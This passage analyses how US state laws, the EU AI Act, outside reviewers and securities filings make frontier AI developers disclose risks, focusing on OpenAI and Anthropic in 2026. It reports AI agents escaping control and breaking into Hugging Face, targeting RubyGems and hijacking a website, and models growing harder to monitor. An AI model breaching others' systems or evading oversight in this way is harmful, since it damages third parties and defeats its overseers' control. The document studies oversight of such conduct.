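To register in New York or Illinois, a developer must file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and people whom officials can contact. Each state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That limit excludes few products sold online, but it could exclude a model developed and used only in a laboratory outside the state.

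### Federal attempts to override the states

Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after President Trump issued an executive order targeting state AI regulation, as the law firm Jones Walker noted. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress had not passed a replacement by the following summer. Pritzker blamed "special interests" when he signed the Illinois law, according to the Daily Herald, and presented the states' laws as the beginnings of a national framework. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still described the federal government as grappling with the question.

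All three laws let a developer follow a federal standard in place of some or all of the state's requirements, if the state recognises it as equivalent. In California and New York, the federal standard can replace only incident reporting, so the developer would still have to send summaries. In Illinois it can replace the whole act, so a qualifying developer might no longer have to send them. To count as equivalent in Illinois, the federal standard would have to require audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

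Policy groups disagree about whether Congress should simply adopt California's approach. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone would not be enough. Both groups assume that the transparency works, but this is hard to establish when much of the new information goes to a few state employees.

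### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper argue that it can be unclear which internal systems these laws cover, that periodic reports cannot stay current when models change continuously, and that regulators cannot find out for themselves what a company is running. They wrote before Illinois passed its law and before the Hugging Face breach, so both can be used to test their argument.

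On coverage, they object that California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word. This ambiguity has less effect on the summaries, because the duty to send them applies to "internal use" of any extent. The laws do not define internal use either, which is a bigger problem. OpenAI's agents left their first note during a training run and attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A regulator would probably call both internal use, but a company's lawyers could argue that a model in training or under test is not yet in use.

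OpenAI has since asked California to address this more clearly. In August 2026, it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget called this a surprising reversal because OpenAI had opposed California's legislation in 2024.

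Kwon and Casper illustrate the timing problem with a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company regards each change as minor, it need not disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. OpenAI's case suggests that a quarterly summary could still be useful, since one filed at the end of June would have come after the company's staff saw agents reach the internet and before the attack on Hugging Face. But the law requires a summary of assessments, not events, so an accurate summary of an April assessment could have given no hint of trouble.

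Kwon and Casper's strongest point is that a state office receiving only a summary cannot verify what the company says its tests found. Registration helps officials identify the companies, but the leading developers are easy to find anyway, and Kwon and Casper accept that a register does not show which models a company is running. They suggest adding the underlying evaluation data and methods to the confidential filings.

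The Illinois audits partly address this, because they will let someone outside the company compare a summary with the assessment behind it. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law that covers the framework and the summaries. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the full versions of redacted documents, but the company can require the work to be done on its premises and restrict note-taking.

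The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with redactions. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterwards. The law gives state officials a right only to the redacted report, though the public-records exemption suggests that they will sometimes have the full one. The auditor checks compliance with the law, so a developer could pass with an honest summary of a weak assessment if its framework did not commit it to a better one.

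Ziosi and colleagues take a more favourable view of SB 53. They describe it as a "trust but verify" law, which lets companies design their own precautions while government bodies check what they report. They expect it to produce evidence for better rules later, which is a reasonable aim when nobody is sure what the rules should be. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer or demand the assessment behind a summary, so the law so far relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. One contributor to their report now works at the office, which may help.

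### Compliance, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Almost nothing is public about whether companies are sending their summaries. Cal OES gives no count on its reporting page. In August, more than seven months after the law took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the committee that examined the bill, was still unsure whether companies were complying. Her doubts do not show that anyone had broken the law, but if she could not tell, an ordinary Californian probably could not either.

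Outsiders can check a developer's conduct against the documents SB 53 makes it publish, and one group tried within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group based its complaint on the company's own public statements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's framework. The framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. Following the framework had been voluntary, but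 SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. According to OpenAI, the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of its internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

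Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, and requires only that it follow the plan and be honest about it.

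Anyone can form a view about the wording. If the safeguards did apply to every high-risk model, OpenAI would have had trouble pleading good faith, because SB 53 allows that defense for misleading statements but not for failing to follow a framework. The dispute about autonomy is harder for outsiders to judge because the detailed test results and the experts' reasoning were inside OpenAI. The Midas Project could not force the company to produce them, so it could show that the company's conclusion was doubtful but not that it was wrong. Only the attorney general can sue over such a violation, and his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

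The complaint showed that a published framework lets outsiders make a specific accusation without a leak. It also gave every developer a reason to write its next framework more vaguely. Outsiders have no comparable way to challenge an internal-use summary, because only the state office can compare what a company promised with what it filed.

### Customers

None of the three laws requires a developer to list its customers. A transparency report covers a model's intended uses, which a company can describe before it has any customers. The registration statements in New York and Illinois name a private company's larger owners but not its customers, and the confidential summaries cover the developer's own use of its models. All three laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly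 conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the US military did use Claude in Venezuela through Palantir, as the press reported, Anthropic would not have had to mention it in any of these filings.

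## The European Union: records that must be kept and can be demanded

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European Union, although California had not required a report of it. The report went to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models and is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also lets these officials demand the records behind a company's statements, a power that California's emergency office lacks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse.

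### What a provider must write down

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market a provider. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give separate documentation to companies that build products on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes, publish a summary of the content it used for training. Of these documents, Article 53 guarantees the public access only to the summary.

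Annex XI lists the contents of the technical documentation, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, size and release date, how the company trained it and on what data, and how much computing power and energy the training took. An official could learn a lot from this about how a company built a model, but very little about who uses it. The closest item to a record of customer use is the acceptable-use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model but doesn't record what they did.

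Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and document those attempts. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, protect the model against theft, and track, document and report serious incidents. For these models, Annex XI requires a detailed account of the evaluations and their results.

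### What the Code of Practice adds

Because these articles are general, independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 that sets out one way to comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must comply with the same articles in some other way.

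Signatories write a framework much like California's and a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They send the report to the AI Office when the model goes on the market. It contains evaluation results, the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and any reports by outside assessors. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let an official read some of the raw material, which a California summary need not contain, though five samples would almost certainly have missed the few runs behind Anthropic's three incidents.

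Measure 7.1 of the Code requires the Model Report to describe how the model has been used and how the company expects it to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A developer whose model writes much of the code for its successor would therefore have to tell the AI Office. But the report falls due only when the model goes on sale, and the company may have used it internally for months by then. Kwon and Casper point out that for a model used only inside the company, European officials mainly get the framework, which describes procedures rather than what the model can do.

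A company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. New tools or more computing power during use can trigger an update, but the company decides whether the change is big enough.

The Code also sets retention periods, which SB 53 largely does not. Signatories keep the model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, and the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years. These rules would not necessarily have preserved the agents' messages that OpenAI unintentionally erased in July. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission wants providers to track and document relevant information before a serious incident happens. That is the right aim, but it leaves companies to guess which logs will turn out to be relevant.

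### From a request to a fine

The AI Office can begin with an informal conversation, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the Commission wants a binding answer, it sends a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any additional information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. The request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request.

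The phrase "any additional information" is broad enough that the AI Office could plausibly use it to request the messages OpenAI's internal team wrote in late May 2026, because they bear on whether the company was assessing its risks properly.

If the answers are insufficient, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give them access, which can include the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The regulator would set the questions for these experts, whereas METR and Redwood had to negotiate theirs with OpenAI.

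The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the same maximum applies to ignoring a request, giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, or obstructing an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

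Mondaq describes inspections of premises and interviews with staff only for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. For the model itself, the office relies on requests and evaluations, so it cannot enter a developer's premises and search its files.

Most of what officials obtain stays confidential. Article 78 obliges them to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Under the EU's general rules on access to documents, anyone can ask the Commission for a copy, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. This is somewhat more open than California's blanket exemption for internal-use summaries, but it isn't a reliable way for journalists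 to get the records.

### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. More than 30 companies received requests, which came in two sets. One covered security, outside evaluation, and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but Mondaq treats requests about models as binding.

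The Commission at first refused to name the recipients, saying that these were only requests for information and that talks were continuing, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

On 6 November the Commission sent both companies a second set of questions, this time about the incidents themselves. It asked how many had happened, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

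Virkkunen explained the reason to four Portuguese journalists a few days later. She said the companies had been sending incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission, which has a legal right to be told of incidents, had sometimes learned of them from the press.

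Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had not reported the hijacking of the German website either. The company said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

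Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on the meaning of "serious incident". The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but is unclear about how bad an incident must be. For high-risk systems, the law firm Latham & Watkins lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, even by a model the company never releases. This is much wider than California's definition. Even so, Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

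By early December the Commission had announced no fine and no formal proceedings. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier claimed the Act had already forced companies to hand over information but declined to give details. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions about the incidents in late November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the information was confidential, so the public learned of the regulator's plans through a leak.

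The AI Office also has trouble checking what companies tell it. It has about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers that far too few. It took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The EU's power to demand access is weaker if an American company needs Washington's permission to grant it. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. In November, advocacy groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to pay for more of this, because the strictest duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves.

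### Logs and the register of high-risk systems

The Act's main rules on use records apply to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, or for safety functions in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lives, so that somebody can trace what went wrong. If a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

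The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data-protection law, sets a different period. That would have been long enough for Anthropic's July review, but not for somebody who discovers a year later that software rejected their job application. The provider must, however, keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk unless a company adapts it to one of the listed purposes, so these rules do not affect most zero-data-retention contracts.

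Providers must also enter high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them. Public authorities must register their own use of such systems, but private companies do not have to. Once the database is working, anyone will be able to look up a hiring tool and its maker, but not the private employers who bought it.

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section, where the entries are shorter and only the Commission and certain national authorities can read them. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead. If a police or immigration authority develops a high-risk system itself, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, where inspectors with security clearance can consult it. The police have a fair reason to hide how a system detects smugglers, but the secrecy also covers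 the fact that an agency uses a particular product, which is often what a defence lawyer or a reporter would most like to know.

None of this is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for systems in regulated products, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on people's rights and send the results to a national authority. The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

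### Unreleased models, military uses and unknown incidents

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament complain that this leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees, but its explanations do not quite match. In a statement quoted by Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, it said the duties to assess and reduce risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. A Commission official gave a narrower account in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act takes effect if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

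On the broad reading, the AI Office could ask for the test logs of an unreleased model before anything had gone wrong, while on the narrow reading it would have to wait for an escape. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that applying it to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The Hugging Face breach may not clearly resolve those questions, because it involved both a model on sale and an unreleased one.

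Kwon and Casper give another argument that the Act covers models companies use only internally. The Act treats a system as put into service even when a company supplies it for its own use, and Recital 97 treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Companies usually connect the models they use internally to tools and company data, so most of these models would count as on the market. The Act's exemption for scientific research should not help a company using AI to speed up commercial development.

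This argument is reasonable but has two difficulties. First, Recital 97 also exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would probably argue that its research assistants fit this description, and the AI Office could answer that a model which writes the next product's code is essential to providing it. Second, the argument depends on the model being used within the EU, while the leading developers do much of their work in the United States. No court has ruled on either point.

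Military use is a clearer gap. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a contractor runs them. The provider of a general-purpose model on the European market must still document the model's training and testing. But the Act does not require an army's system built on that model to be registered in the database or to keep logs, and Annex XI does not require the provider to name the army as a customer.

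Even where the Act clearly applies, an official must have some idea of what to request. The November questions show a partial solution. Once the Commission knew of a few incidents, it could ask how many others there had been, and a company that hid one would risk a large fine. But a company that has never searched its transcripts can report only what it has found. The Commission also needed a reason to ask, which came from the companies' own disclosures, outside researchers and the press.

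The AI Office has opened channels for outsiders and insiders to alert it, including an anonymous one for whistleblowers. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model have a separate right to complain about those duties. That right does not extend to a business whose servers the model broke into, unless it also builds on that model.

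## Anthropic's risk report, its outside review and its stock-market filing

Hardly anyone outside an AI developer can tell when its research speeds up. A break-in, by contrast, leaves a victim who may complain, and the European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents partly because one victim had spoken up. Faster research matters because a company whose models help to build their successors has less time to check each model before work starts on the next. In 2026 the public learned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from three sources: the company's own risk report in August, an assessment by METR in November, and the papers Anthropic filed to sell shares.

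Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it wrote for itself, sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI fits two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models with little or no human help.) By then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. So it matters whether research is moving "nearly twice as fast" or "twice as fast", but the estimates are too rough to tell the two apart.

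### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic's 186-page report covered February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products, and that research was significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to a security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company seemed less confident of this than before, because the models had become too capable for its best tests of research tasks.

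The report was candid in places. Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at less than two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. The public sentence is a defensible summary of a best guess, but it omits the uncertainty, which readers most needed to know about because the threshold was two.

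In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR judged that the public report "understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

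Only somebody who had read both versions could have made that comparison. If METR had not, it would have taken an employee.

In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude to show much. That report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

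### What METR saw

METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 people. It could also examine scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, headcount, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and forecasts, according to a list quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models.

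The scores for unreleased models made the most difference to the findings. Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As thezvi points out, a sceptic looking only at the public models could still argue that scores had jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. When METR added the internal models, it found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

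The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure for Anthropic fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger than it was.

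Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Staff who voted by emoji in Slack polls estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right because an engineer who writes code twelve times faster still has to wait for training runs to finish.

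The benchmark figures alone would not support much confidence in "about twice". METR also based its confidence on other evidence, most of which is missing from the published version.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and tell readers which findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of that material, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

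Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, expanded on this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give rivals a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

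This argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, a public account of what speeds it up could do real harm. The argument is less convincing as a reason to cut forecasts, since a date or a growth rate need not reveal a method. It also doesn't justify withholding the report from a government, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

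Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that agents used inside the companies would go rogue. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a rival gains far more from reading how a company trains models faster than from reading about its misbehaving agents.

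### What changes when the readers are investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June and filed publicly on 26 October. Reuters had seen the draft by late September, presumably because somebody leaked it. Unlike most disclosures in the AI industry, this one had a deadline, because US rules require a company to publish the document before it starts marketing the shares. The leak therefore revealed the contents only about four weeks early.

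The S-1 also carries more legal risk than a safety report. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement misstates a material fact, or omits one that the rules require or that is needed to keep the rest from misleading. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to ask hard questions beforehand. If the August report was misleading, the main legal risk was a suit by California's attorney general under SB 53, which has a low maximum penalty and a good-faith defence. Investors might try to bring a fraud claim over a safety report, but they would have to prove much more than a mistake.

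On 2 November Anthropic amended its S-1 to warn investors that it might soon meet the threshold, though it had not classified any current model as past it, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*. It also admitted that it had recognised past large accelerations only after they happened. METR published three days later. On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 again and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

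Under the policy, expected acceleration counts as well as observed acceleration, so this was a legitimate basis. It also meant Anthropic did not have to concede that the August report had been wrong.

METR's findings may have forced the change, but McCandlish had already promised on 5 November that the company would soon explain where it stood against its policy. The company's lawyers would also have had reasons to want the change. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court let investors sue over risk warnings that treated a problem as hypothetical when it had already happened. METR had publicly called it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold in July, so leaving "may soon" in the prospectus could have exposed the company to a similar claim. Anthropic also could not rely on the statutory protection for many company forecasts, because it does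 not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public.

A company's disclosure duties depend on what is material. Under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The speed of Anthropic's research easily meets that test. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post on the blog thezvi, interprets the core of the business plan as getting models to improve their successors, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

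The test works less well for safety, because a danger to other people counts only if it could affect an investor's decision. If an agent escapes but harms nobody and costs the company nothing, the incident may be very informative to a regulator but immaterial to a shareholder. The rules also don't require companies to disclose test transcripts or evaluation methods. A long list of risks isn't necessarily candid, since a company protects itself from lawsuits by warning about everything. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the draft, compared with 48 describing the business.

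They found no figure in those pages for what Anthropic spends on safety research. A few weeks earlier, the company had voluntarily published a related figure, the share of its AI research compute that went to safety. It was about 6% in a sample week in July, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so METR did not get to verify the figure.

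### Large customers

Because investors need to know whether a company depends on a few buyers, American accounting rules require it to disclose when a single customer brings in 10% or more of its revenue, and how much revenue that customer brings in, but not the customer's name. The SEC used to require the name if losing the customer would seriously damage the business. In 2020 it replaced that rule with a more general duty to describe any material dependence on particular customers, including governments. Companies no longer automatically have to name such a customer, but they might still have to if leaving out the name would mislead investors.

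No customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment-research firm Sacra. The five largest together accounted for about a quarter, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

These percentages represent very large sums. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, and thezvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. A customer could have spent over $3 billion in those nine months without reaching the 10% line. The accounting rules treat the whole US federal government as one customer, but a $200 million military contract would still have been only about 0.6% of revenue. If the military bought through a contractor, the sale could appear in the accounts as a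 sale to the contractor.

The S-1 is much more informative about suppliers than about customers. Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion under its arrangements with SpaceX's AI business. Investors can see which companies provide the computers that run Claude because these commitments are so large. They learn a customer's identity only if that customer is similarly important to Anthropic's finances, and the customers of most interest to the public may be quite small.

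### Who chooses the reviewer

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It deserves credit for disclosing all of this, but a reviewer that depends on companies for future access is in a weak position to criticise them, even if it is honest.

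The best evidence that METR kept its independence is that it publicly contradicted the August report weeks before Anthropic hoped to list its shares. By thezvi's account, the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own view. Still, the finding was not entirely unwelcome, because models that improve twice as fast attract some investors even as they frighten safety researchers. Elbadil reports that sceptics saw an element of marketing in Anthropic's talk of self-improving AI. A finding that was bad for both safety and sales would be a harder test of the arrangement.

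If a reviewer working on these terms reports a fault, that finding deserves a lot of weight, because the company had every opportunity to explain the evidence away. The weight of a finding of no fault depends largely on what the reviewer was free to examine. For example, METR could not confirm how Anthropic divided its compute, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face breach.

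Anthropic has since offered better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October the company gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. McCandlish describes this as separate from the work behind the November reports. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Reviewers on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

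Even METR is still not allowed to see customer data, so an outside assessor with the best access on offer could spend months inside Anthropic and be unable to report who was using Claude for what.

The companies object to freer publication mainly because information relevant to a model's risks can also be valuable intellectual property. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, although Anthropic later became more flexible. Experts told Reuters they also worried about reviewers' independence, because developers choose who reviews them.

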